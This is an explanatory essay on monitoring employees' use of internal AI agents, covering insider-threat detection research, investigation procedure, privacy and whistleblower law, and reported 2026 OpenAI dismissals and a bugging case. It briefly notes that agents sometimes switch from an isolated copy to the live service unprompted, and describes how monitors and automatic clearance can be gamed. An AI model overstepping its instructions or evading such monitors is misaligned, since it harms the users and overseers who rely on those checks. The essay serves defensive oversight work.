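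A ticket is an entry in the system a company uses to assign and track work. It's the quickest thing to check but also the easiest to fake if engineers can open their own tickets, so the reviewer needs to see who requested the work and who approved it. Even a genuine ticket proves only that somebody should be doing the test. An intruder who has taken over an engineer's account can read her tickets and choose one as cover.

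The reviewer can use the target to judge how much harm the request could do. An attack that endangers no accounts on an isolated copy could affect every user on the live service. But an agent sometimes switches between the two without instructions, so the reviewer also has to check who chose the target.

Timing is weaker evidence. The second engineer's grant has expired, which should have ended his access, so the first question is why he could still use the model. The company may have extended the grant and forgotten to update the record.

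The destination of the output is probably the strongest of the four signals. A security engineer may have good reasons to test a live system at short notice, but it's hard to think of a good reason to send customers' session keys to private storage. But this signal is also the last to appear, so the keys may already have been sent by the time the reviewer can see their destination.

An honest engineer can fail several of these tests at once. Suppose an intruder breaks into the company's systems. To find out what the intruder can reach, the engineer on duty runs the same request against the live service. She hasn't had time to open a ticket, and she posts the results in a chat channel for her colleagues. Her actions differ from a thief's only in their purpose. The company can reduce the confusion by creating an incident number as soon as someone declares an emergency and attaching it to every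 session that follows. A second person should confirm that the emergency is real, because a thief could also declare one.

An investigating agent can look up most of this context before a person sees the case. If it cleared 380 of the 400 security tests in the earlier example because the ticket, target, timing and destination all matched, reviewers would receive 20 security cases and 12 others, or 32 false cases a day instead of 212. For this to work, the company has to connect its ticket system, access grants and network logs to the review and keep them accurate. Improving these records may well reduce false alarms more than using a better model would.

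Automatic clearance also gives a dishonest engineer a way to avoid review. If sessions with matching paperwork are always cleared, he can steal during an authorised test. The company should therefore have people read a random sample of the cleared sessions, especially those that used models with reduced safeguards.

### What research on insider detection can add

Researchers were trying to find disloyal employees in computer records long before companies had AI agents to monitor. The usual records are logins, opened files, emails, visited websites and the use of portable drives. A program builds a baseline of normal activity for each person or job, then gives unusual days or actions a high score. It rarely needs examples of real crimes to learn from. This helps because companies seldom publish any.

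Much of this work relies on synthetic data. The best-known collection comes from the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University, and Glasser and Lindauer (2013) explain how it was made in *Bridging the Gap*. Software simulates employees at work in an imaginary company, and the designers add a few who steal files or sabotage systems. Researchers then know who is guilty, which they almost never would with real records.

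*Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (Tuor, Kaplan, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2017) used a version of this data that simulates a company with 4,000 users, five of them malicious. Its neural network learned to predict each person's behaviour and gave high scores to behaviour that was hard to predict. With the best model, malicious events scored higher than about 95.5% of all activity on average. That would spare analysts a great deal of reading, but among the 200,000 daily sessions in the earlier example, a harmful session with that ranking would still have about 9,000 sessions above it. This could be useful as a first stage, but nobody could act on the score alone.

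Given the same records, language models can also explain why a combination of events looks suspicious. *Audit-LLM* (Song, Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that does this. One agent divides the investigation into smaller questions, and another writes tools to answer them, since the logs are too long for a model to read at once. Two more agents each reach a conclusion, then compare their evidence and debate until they agree. The system did better than earlier methods on three public datasets. It resembles the investigating agent in a staged review and has a similar weakness. If the two agents that reach conclusions run on the same model, they may agree because they've made the same mistake.

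One of the three datasets was a version of the Carnegie Mellon data in which 70 of the 1,000 employees are malicious. At that rate, the company with 4,000 staff would have 280 malicious employees. A method that looks precise when 7% of staff are malicious can still overwhelm its users with false alarms at a real company, where the share is much lower. Anyone using such a result should first recalculate it with a realistic base rate.

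Simulated employees are also too easy to tell apart, because the innocent and the malicious ones both behave as their designers expected. A detection program may simply learn how the designers wrote the data. In *Chimera*, Yu, Xie, Hu and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents play the staff of three organisations, hold meetings and carry out 15 kinds of insider attack. They then tested existing detection methods on the records using the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that were correct, and is 1 for a perfect result. The methods averaged 0.83 on this slightly more realistic but still simulated data, compared with 0.99 on the Carnegie Mellon data.

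Data from real people has different problems. For *TWOS*, Harilal, Toffalini, Castellanos and colleagues (2017) recorded 24 people during a five-day competition in which some participants had chances to use others' accounts or betray their own teams. But the participants were playing a game, and their careers were not at risk. A study this small also contains too few betrayals to show how often a detection method would miss one.

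None of these datasets focuses on what employees ask AI agents to do. A developer could fill the gap with artificial transcripts of dishonest sessions, but a language model would probably write many of them. The monitor might then learn to recognise the way language models write dishonest requests, and miss a dishonest engineer who writes the way he usually does.

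## Investigating an employee fairly and lawfully

If only about one in 13 cases that reach a human reviewer is real, as in the earlier example, the company needs a procedure that stops the thief quickly without treating the other twelve people as thieves.

Suppose that one evening someone uses a researcher's account to ask an agent to find every document about the safety tests of an unreleased model, summarise them and save the summary in a private folder. The researcher works on a different model. The same prompt could come from an intruder, from a researcher who plans to sell the summary, or from one who is about to change teams. It could also come from a researcher who believes the company skipped an important test and wants to tell a regulator.

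### From a flag to a decision

OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have published the procedure they follow when they suspect an employee. At each step, any such procedure has to compare the harm of acting too late with the harm of accusing the wrong person. If p is the chance that the session is harmful, it makes sense to act now when:

p × harm of waiting > (1 − p) × harm of acting against an innocent person

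With p at 1 in 13, the harm of waiting has to be more than 12 times the harm of a mistake. Suspending an agent's access for an hour could easily pass this test, because an innocent researcher would lose only an hour. Dismissing the researcher would almost certainly fail it. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, and a company is likely to misjudge them in its own favour, because the delay harms the company while a false accusation harms the employee.

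The reviewer should begin with records that don't require reading what the researcher wrote, such as his assignments, access grants and login device. If the researcher is due to join the other team on Monday, the reviewer can close the case in ten minutes. The check needs a time limit, perhaps an hour, because an intruder could keep copying files during a long one. The reviewer can work from a case number instead of a name. Asking the researcher's manager might be quicker, but the manager may still remember the suspicion at the next pay review.

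If the context doesn't explain the session, someone has to decide who may read the transcript. It might mention the researcher's health, job applications or opinion of his boss, and a colleague who reads these things can't unlearn them. A sensible rule would let one trained investigator who doesn't work with him read the flagged session once a lawyer outside the security team agrees. Reading his other sessions would require a second approval. If the account can reach model weights and no lawyer is available overnight, the investigator can read the session first and justify it in the morning. Anyone the researcher criticises in the transcript should stay out of the case.

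The company should copy the evidence before anyone speaks to the employee, because logs expire and a guilty person may delete things. The copy should include anything that might clear him, such as a message in which a colleague asked for the summary. Copying does an innocent person little harm if the company seals the copy and deletes it when the case closes.

The investigator should then usually ask the employee about the activity. A question such as "What were you working on Thursday evening?" lets the employee explain without being accused. Asking early can warn a thief, who may move the files or agree on a story with an accomplice, but waiting can leave an innocent employee under suspicion for weeks over something they could have explained in five minutes. The investigator should delay only for a specific reason, such as a second suspect, and should still set a date for asking.

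The company can limit access at any stage, and should remove no more than it needs to. If an intruder seems to be using the account, the company should lock all of it immediately, since the researcher loses an afternoon's work at most. If it suspects the researcher himself, it can close the other team's folders and let him carry on with his own work. His colleagues will notice a full suspension and draw conclusions, but it may still be right if he can reach something the company could never get back, such as model weights.

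Someone other than the investigator should make the decision, because a person who has spent two weeks building a case tends to believe it. The decision-maker should state in writing what the researcher did, which rule he broke, what the evidence is and how he explained himself. Colleagues may know something that helps or hurts his case, so they need a confidential way to report it. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* relays a Washington Post report that staff had no confidential way to speak to investigators in the inquiry that preceded Sam Altman's return to OpenAI's board in 2024.

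A company might give a warning if a breach is more likely than not, but dismissal should require clearer evidence, because so few companies build frontier models that a reputation for leaking could end a career. Once the company has limited the employee's access, it can take a few more days to be sure.

An appeal poses even less risk to the company's security, since the limits on access can stay in place until it ends. The person who hears it should have had no part in the first decision, and the researcher should see the evidence against him. If the company is concerned that this would reveal how its monitors work, it can usually show him the session but withhold the detection rule. If he wins, the company should tell everyone who knew of the suspicion that it was wrong.

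### Keeping security records out of performance reviews

Transcripts are a poor measure of ability, since a good engineer may ask basic questions to check an agent's work. A manager deciding on promotions would still be tempted to use them, because they show who asks basic questions, whose agents keep failing and who stops work at four. If staff think their questions affect their pay, some will switch to personal accounts that the company doesn't record.

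Open access would also make it easy to punish people on a pretext. A year of almost anyone's sessions probably contains a broken rule, such as a password pasted into a prompt. A manager who wanted to get rid of a critic could search the critic's sessions until a real violation turned up, then give that as the reason for the dismissal.

A written rule can list the permitted purposes for accessing transcripts, such as investigating a security flag, answering a court order and testing the monitors. To enforce the rule, the company can set up the transcript store to require the number of an open case with every request and check that the requested session belongs to that case. The company should record refused requests as well as successful ones.

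| Request | Does the store allow it? |
|---|---|
| An investigator opens the flagged session in an open case | Yes |
| The same investigator opens the researcher's sessions from last year | Only after the lawyer agrees to widen the case |
| A manager asks for her team's sessions before pay reviews | No, because managers have no access |
| The head of security searches everyone's sessions for the word "regulator" | No, because finding possible whistleblowers is not a permitted purpose |

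An investigator will occasionally find something serious but unrelated to security, such as a threat of violence. The rule should list the few such matters she may report, and a lawyer should check each one. A rule that lets her report anything "inappropriate" does not limit her much.

Some security specialists would like to feed information from personnel files into the monitors. A monitor could then watch an engineer who has just missed a promotion more closely, because he may be more likely to steal. But most people who miss a promotion steal nothing, and this would subject them to closer surveillance too. An investigator with an open case may have good reason to check whether someone has resigned, but that is a much narrower use of personnel files than giving every employee a permanent risk score.

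### Monitoring law in the United States

Where an employee works largely determines which privacy rules apply. The main U.S. federal law is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which restricts intercepting messages and accessing stored ones without authorization. It has exceptions for consent and for the provider of the service that stores the messages. An employer that tells its staff that it monitors them can therefore usually read what they type into its own AI tools. The exceptions don't give it a general right to access an employee's personal accounts.

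The National Labor Relations Act bars employers from spying on employees who act together over pay or working conditions. It protects most private-sector staff, whether or not they have a union, but not supervisors. Searching transcripts for people discussing a petition about working hours could break this law, even if the transcripts are on the company's own system.

Since May 2022, New York has required private employers that monitor email, telephone or internet use to tell new employees in writing, obtain their acknowledgement and post the notice where staff can see it. This rule probably covers an internal AI tool that staff use over a network. It exempts processes that manage the volume of traffic solely to maintain or protect the system, but not monitoring that targets individuals. The fines are small for a frontier AI company, at $500 for a first offence, $1,000 for a second and $3,000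 for each one after that.

California gives employees more control over their personal information. Since January 2023, its consumer privacy law has fully covered the staff of large businesses. They can ask what information their employer holds, request a copy and have mistakes corrected. They can also ask for deletion, although the employer may keep what it needs for security. The employer's use of the information must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it was collected, or to another compatible purpose. This limit gives legal support to a rule against using security transcripts in pay reviews.

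Businesses in California also have until January 2027 to comply with new rules on automated decisions. These apply when software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in important decisions such as dismissal. A monitor that only refers cases to a person who investigates them would probably fall outside the rules. The rules might apply if a manager approves every recommendation without reading the evidence.

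Another California law limits employers' demands to see an employee's personal social media, which it defines broadly enough to include text messages. An employer may still ask for messages it reasonably believes are relevant to a misconduct investigation, but may use them only for that investigation or a related proceeding.

### Monitoring law in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for collecting personal data. Employers usually can't rely on consent, because staff may be afraid to refuse. They more often argue that their legitimate interest in security outweighs the intrusion. They must also tell employees about the monitoring, collect no more data than they need and use it only for purposes compatible with the original one. Before monitoring staff systematically, they will usually have to assess the risks in writing. Employees can request their data,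 and the regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have serious effects.

The leading human rights case concerns Yahoo Messenger chats rather than chats with an AI model. Bogdan Bărbulescu, an engineer in charge of sales at a Romanian company, set up an account at his employer's request to answer customers. In July 2007 the company recorded his messages for several days, then accused him of using the account for personal purposes. When he denied it, the company produced a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them about his health and sex life. It then dismissed him.

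A company in Romania monitored an employee's messages and dismissed him for breaking its ban on personal use of its equipment. Romania's courts upheld the dismissal, but in 2017 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, by eleven votes to six, that they had failed to protect his private life. They had not established whether he knew in advance that his employer might read the content of his messages. The judges said national courts should also consider how far the monitoring went, whether the employer had a good reason for it, whether a less intrusive method would have worked, what happened to the employee as a result and what safeguards he had.

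The judgment allows monitoring, including reading messages when there is a strong enough reason. But an AI company with European staff would be unwise to rely on a policy that says only that it "logs use of internal tools". The policy should say that software reads the prompts and that people sometimes do too.

In some countries the company also has to involve a works council, a body that employees elect to represent them. In Germany, the employer needs the works council's agreement to use technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. The courts apply this rule to technology capable of such monitoring, even if the employer doesn't plan to use it that way. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. In France, the employer must inform and consult the equivalent body before introducing the monitoring, but doesn't need its agreement.

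In January 2024, a labour court in Hamburg refused a works council's request to stop staff from using ChatGPT, partly because the employees used private accounts whose contents their employer couldn't see. An AI company that stores its employees' sessions would have difficulty making that argument.

### Could the EU's AI Act cover the monitor?

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including AI intended to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers. A model that reads staff sessions to find dishonest employees seems to fit this description. It observes what people do and assesses whether their behaviour is suspicious, and someone may lose their job as a result.

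A company could argue that its monitor has a different purpose, since the classification depends on what the provider intends a system to do. OpenAI's monitors, for example, look mainly for misbehaving agents. The argument is fairly good for a monitor that checks only whether an agent stayed within its instructions. It gets weaker if the company also uses the monitor to look for thieves, or regularly uses its output in disciplinary cases.

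The act also has an exception for systems that don't pose a significant risk, for example because they only prepare material for a human assessment. But the exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their behaviour or reliability. A monitor that scores each employee against a baseline would probably count as profiling. A monitor for staff misuse is therefore probably high-risk, while a monitor strictly for agents may not be. No court seems to have decided the question.

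These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the date for this category to 2 December 2027. From then on, a company whose monitor qualifies would have to tell affected workers and their representatives before using it, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs. Someone dismissed largely because of its output could ask for an explanation of its role. A monitor already in use before the deadline would come under most of these rules only after a significant change to its design. OpenAI has rebuilt its monitors often, so it might make such a change soon after the deadline.

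### Searching for the source of a leak

A company can also use its internal models to investigate leaks. The Decoder, citing a report in The Information based on a person familiar with the matter, described a special version of ChatGPT that OpenAI uses for this. When a news article reveals internal information, the security team gives the text to the model. It searches internal documents, Slack messages and emails for the same information, then suggests possible sources by showing who had access. It's unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

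If the report is accurate, the tool speeds up work that investigators have always done. OpenAI has good reasons to look for leaks, since a competitor could benefit from a published description of its training methods. But a list of people who had access is weak evidence against any one of them. If 200 employees could open a document and one of them leaked it, the average person on the list has a 1 in 200 chance of being the source. The journalist's source may also be someone who isn't on the list, such as a board member or a person who heard about the document in conversation.

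The search also cannot distinguish an article about a stolen design from one about a hidden safety failure, because it starts only from the published text. The article about the safety failure might draw on a complaint that an employee lawfully made to a regulator. Before running the search, a lawyer should therefore consider whether it could expose someone the law protects. The company should also limit such searches to real secrets. If it runs one whenever an article is embarrassing, staff will reasonably suspect that the tool's purpose is to silence them.

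In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. The public did not learn at the time what they had allegedly leaked.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three more researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all of whom worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside research organisation that examined it.

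A Wall Street Journal account republished by Mint describes how the investigation began. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. Within weeks, OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

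Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and METR had hired him to help analyse the records of the attack. He denies giving confidential information to The Information. The investigators found that some of the researchers had sent him disappearing messages. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

The company and the researchers disagree about nearly everything that followed from this.

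| Issue | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | They broke clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and not only in work with an outside evaluator | The company used pretexts to remove people who raised concerns or worked with outside safety groups |
| Confidential information | The investigation found a serious breach of trust that went beyond what their letter describes | They never shared any outside the company |
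| Signal | The company had not approved its use, but this was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are a basic security practice, and OpenAI's leaders cited them as a reason |
| An executive's inbox | Wang's access was not itself a problem | Wang had asked to lose the access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once |
| Explanation | It generally keeps employment matters private | They received no written explanation of what they had mishandled |

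In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI's research leaders said that staff debate safety every day, often very critically. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and forgives mistakes made in good faith. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics. The company did not link the dismissals to the researchers' contact with METR.

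According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak wrote that a company representative told him privately that he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. Balesni says he heard that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He had been working on a proposal that AI companies should avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning from people. He told the Journal that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets from it before sharing it.

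Both sides could be telling the truth as they see it. A researcher with permission to discuss a proposal might include a detail the permission didn't cover, believing it was harmless. OpenAI might regard the same detail as one of its most valuable secrets. Reports differ on what was in the suspected leak. The Journal describes the information as the internal design of OpenAI's models, while Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, relays a Bloomberg report that at least some of it was about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

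Outsiders can't determine whether the researchers leaked anything, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers can't prove that they never sent something. The disappearing messages might have shown a leak or cleared the people accused of one, so losing them hurt both sides. Having messages set to disappear is weak evidence on its own, because people who handle sensitive material might do it out of ordinary caution as well as to hide something.

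The procedure is easier to judge. OpenAI interviewed the researchers before it fired them, and removing all three at once made sense if it believed its secrets were at risk. The request to see their phones may well have been lawful in California if the company reasonably thought the messages were relevant. But if the researchers' account of the meetings is right, they left without written reasons they could check or answer, and none of them has described a chance to appeal. That would be a fault even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them. Privacy is a good reason not to publish the details, but it doesn't explain withholding them from the researchers themselves.

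The evidence described in the published accounts came from phones, a messaging app and an inbox. Nothing in those accounts indicates that OpenAI used the researchers' AI sessions against them. The case still matters for monitoring how staff use models, because an employee deciding whether to ask an internal model about a safety problem has to guess what the company might do with the question.

In a four-page letter published on 8 October, the researchers wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Three weeks later, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They also asked for a promise that OpenAI would not fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

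The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

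### What whistleblower law protects

Whether the researchers legally count as whistleblowers depends largely on whom they told. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, who says California law generally protects people who report to the government or inside their own company. It doesn't protect disclosures to the press or to private groups such as METR. Bullock thought it probably shouldn't, though he had not decided whether OpenAI was right to fire the researchers.

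California's general whistleblower law covers employees in every industry, but mainly when they report something they reasonably believe breaks the law. SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026 and also protects reports of certain dangers that may not be illegal. An employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk", or that the developer has violated SB 53 itself.

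A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The largest developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee goes to court and shows that his report contributed to his dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway.

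SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher probably qualifies, but an accountant who comes across an alarming document may not, and contractors don't. Reporting a serious danger that falls below the threshold for a catastrophe is protected only if the developer has also broken the law.

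The dismissed researchers had raised concerns inside OpenAI and had also talked to outsiders. SB 53 might help them if they could show that their internal complaints described the kind of danger the law requires and contributed to their dismissal, even though their contact with Greenblatt is unprotected. OpenAI says the complaints played no part in the dismissal.

The researcher who summarised the safety tests on a Thursday evening is in a similar position. If he sends a well-founded report to the attorney general, the law may protect the report, but whether it also protects every search he made and every file he copied beforehand is less clear. A federal trade secrets law gives people immunity for disclosing secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, but not for giving the same secrets to a newspaper.

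The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would go further. It would cover contractors as well as current and former employees. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect reports of security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, and of a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November.

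The EU's whistleblower directive is broader in that it sometimes protects people who go public. They must usually have reported the breach to the authorities first and seen no action, or have reasonable grounds to believe that it poses an imminent danger to the public. In a June 2024 open letter, current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind asked for something similar, calling on AI companies not to punish staff who speak publicly after internal channels have failed (Sherry, *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*).

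Companies can also give staff an approved way to talk to outsiders. Anthropic has told its employees to share information with METR, except in categories such as model design. Under OpenAI's November agreements, assessors can talk to its researchers and engineers. However, one assessor, Apollo Research, can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Korbak has asked companies for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules would also let investigators compare a suspicious message with what the company had allowed.

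## The OpenAI engineer charged with recording meetings

The evidence in another OpenAI case from the same autumn includes questions that prosecutors say an engineer asked AI tools, unlike the published evidence against the three safety researchers.

Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and US permanent resident, joined OpenAI's product team in July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. He has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications, and has not yet been tried.

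### The allegations in order

Alfozan allegedly began by asking a workplace AI tool ordinary office questions. According to the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, between 17 August and 16 September he asked about meeting rooms, when they were free, and where outside partners usually met OpenAI's staff. He also asked for a list of the day's meetings in one room. Help Net Security's *OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly trying to eavesdrop on executive meetings* (2026) adds that he asked for building addresses and the locations of "leadership and exec".

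Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times, says Alfozan also asked repeatedly about OpenAI's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Ministry officials visited OpenAI's offices on 9 September. Prosecutors say he looked for information about the visit and later asked for details of the meeting and any related internal context, such as Slack messages.

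From 24 to 30 September, someone used a chatbot account associated with Alfozan's wife to ask how to build, install, hide and remotely access an audio recorder. Prosecutors attribute the prompts to Alfozan. Help Net Security reports that they say the account shared "multiple identifiers and attributes" with his own chatbot account. They also say that prompts from 27 and 28 September mentioned the MAC address (a number that identifies a device on a network) of the recorder OpenAI later found.

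OpenAI found the recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, and concluded that it had been there for about two days. The company then put a camera in the room, and on 5 October the camera filmed Alfozan apparently looking behind the television. That day he also left a bag in another room, and security staff found a similar recorder in it, along with his wallet and ID. India TV's *Saudi man planted recording device at OpenAI HQ in US* reports that he later collected the bag from lost property and said some items were missing, but according to prosecutors he didn't mention the recorder.

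The FBI arrested the engineer on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day. He had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, according to IT之家.

On 23 November, prosecutors told the court that they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer. Antena 3 reports more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. Dozens of the files were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI in September. Mint's *OpenAI spying case* (2026), citing Bloomberg, says that he allegedly transcribed several meetings and sorted the files by date and content. Investigators believe he uploaded some of the files to Dropbox. They also found a photograph on his phone of a confidential document about one of OpenAI's partnerships.

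### The defence's account

Alfozan's lawyers say the government has no evidence that he worked for Saudi intelligence. They describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, a defense that concerns his motive more than whether he made the recordings. They also say he cooperated with investigators and gave them access to his phone.

William Pernik, who represented Alfozan in October, called the allegations "wholly out of character" and said the family had booked the flight in advance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*. Pernik urged people not to make assumptions based on his client's nationality. After the arrest, a Saudi military official booked flights out of the country for Alfozan's wife and infant son. David Rizk, another of Alfozan's lawyers, says that the official is her brother-in-law and that she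 left because of a visa problem.

Prosecutors have suggested that he has closer ties to the Saudi state, though they haven't charged him over them. They say he often exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the royal family, who wanted him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia. But according to Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026), prosecutors didn't say in their filing whether this person told him to record anything.

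The judge who had refused bail in October ordered the engineer's release on 24 November on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A week earlier, prosecutors had told the court they knew of no evidence of spying, trade-secret theft or work for a foreign state. At the bail hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on the engineer's computer. Both statements could be true, because having such material is not enough to prove theft.

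The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay. Constantin (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*, reports that the trial judge was worried that the defence wasn't getting all the evidence it should. The public has therefore seen mostly the prompts that the prosecution selected.

### What each record would have shown

OpenAI could have had some of the relevant records before it found the recorder, but others were outside its reach.

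| Date in 2026 | Alleged activity | Where the record would be | Unusual for an engineer? | Check that could have flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 August to 16 September | Questions about rooms, calendars and executives' locations | OpenAI's workplace tool | Not individually, but perhaps as a series | Compare the rooms with those he was allowed to book |
| Around 9 September | Questions about the Saudi ministry's visit | OpenAI's workplace tool | Yes, unless he had a role in the visit | Compare the request with the list of people involved |
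| September | Recording dozens of meetings | His personal computer | Yes | A physical search of the rooms |
| 24 to 30 September | Questions about building and hiding a recorder | His wife's chatbot account | Yes, but a common hobby question at home | None in staff-use monitoring |
| 28 to 30 September | A recorder behind the television | The recorder, corridor cameras and possibly network logs | Yes | A physical search, or an alert about an unknown device |
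| 5 October | Looking behind the television | The new camera | Yes | The camera |

An office tool probably receives hundreds of questions like the ones about rooms every week, because engineers need rooms and need to know where to meet visitors. The questions look sinister when considered alongside a hidden recorder. Alfozan's job might have made them look even more innocent to a reviewer. According to India TV, the website of a Saudi investment firm where he was a partner says he led engineering work on AI agents and OpenAI's data platform. A reviewer could easily have mistaken an odd question for a test of the tool.

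The best clue may have been the room where OpenAI found the recorder. Only executives and their assistants could book it, according to the Los Angeles Times, so most engineers had little reason to study its calendar. A monitor could flag anyone who repeatedly asks about a room they can't book. This would sometimes flag an engineer hoping to speak to an executive between meetings, but a reviewer could quickly clear that up. It is unclear from the reports whether this was the "particular room" in Alfozan's question. If it wasn't, the rule might have missed him.

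The company could also have the tool refuse such a question. If an employee can't book a room, the tool could say only whether it's busy, without naming the meeting or the attendees. Agents commonly have access to more information than their users need. Published accounts describe what Alfozan asked but not what the tool answered, so nobody outside the case can tell without a full transcript whether it gave him anything useful.

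Alfozan's questions about Saudi meetings are harder to judge fairly. Antena 3 describes him as the company's only Saudi employee and says he hosted a round table that the communications minister attended in September. He therefore had a personal interest in the ministry's visit, whether or not he was planning anything. A rule that treated a Saudi employee's questions about Saudi meetings as suspicious would mostly flag people for their nationality, and might well break discrimination law. A better rule would apply to everyone who asks for internal messages about a confidential meeting they have no part in. A reviewer would still need to know about Alfozan's outside role before deciding whether his interest was reasonable.

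OpenAI's own monitors mainly check for misbehaving agents, so they were unlikely to react when an agent looked up a meeting for an employee.

### Which tools were involved

The October complaint refers to a "productivity tool" without naming it. Antena 3, following the Financial Times, says it was Codex, which many employees use for much more than code. If so, an automated monitor had probably scanned the conversations, because OpenAI says it was already monitoring nearly all of its coding agents' traffic. By August, OpenAI had made no such claim about its other workplace tools. Whichever tool it was, it kept some record of the questions, because prosecutors quote from that record.

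Nobody has publicly confirmed which chatbot received the questions about the recorder. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* notes that the public filing doesn't establish that it was ChatGPT. If it was, OpenAI held the prompts as a customer's data. Its staff monitoring would still have had no reason to look at the account, because it wasn't an employee's, and searching customers' private chats to investigate staff would raise serious privacy problems. If another company ran the chatbot, OpenAI couldn't have seen the prompts without that company's help or a court order. The comparison between the wife's account and Alfozan's own would be easiest for a company that ran both, but this is only a hint that both accounts were on the same service.

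The shared identifiers might show that both accounts ran on the same laptop or connection, but not who was typing, especially in a couple's home. The MAC address is stronger evidence because it links the prompts to a particular recorder, but it doesn't show who typed them either.

Most of these prompts would have seemed unremarkable to a chatbot provider. They were requests for help to "build a continuous audio recorder", improve its sound and encrypt its memory card. The recorder was based on a small circuit board that costs $24 on Amazon, and hobbyists ask similar questions when they build baby monitors. The questions about hiding the recorder were more suspicious, but they may not have shown where the user planned to put it.

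### The recordings may have started first

An alert about the chatbot prompts might have come too late anyway. Prosecutors say Alfozan recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September. If so, he must have started by about 10 September, two weeks before the first published prompt about building a recorder. He may have written those prompts to improve an earlier device. To prevent the recording, a monitor would have had to identify him between 17 August and about 10 September, when the only known signs were questions about rooms and meetings.

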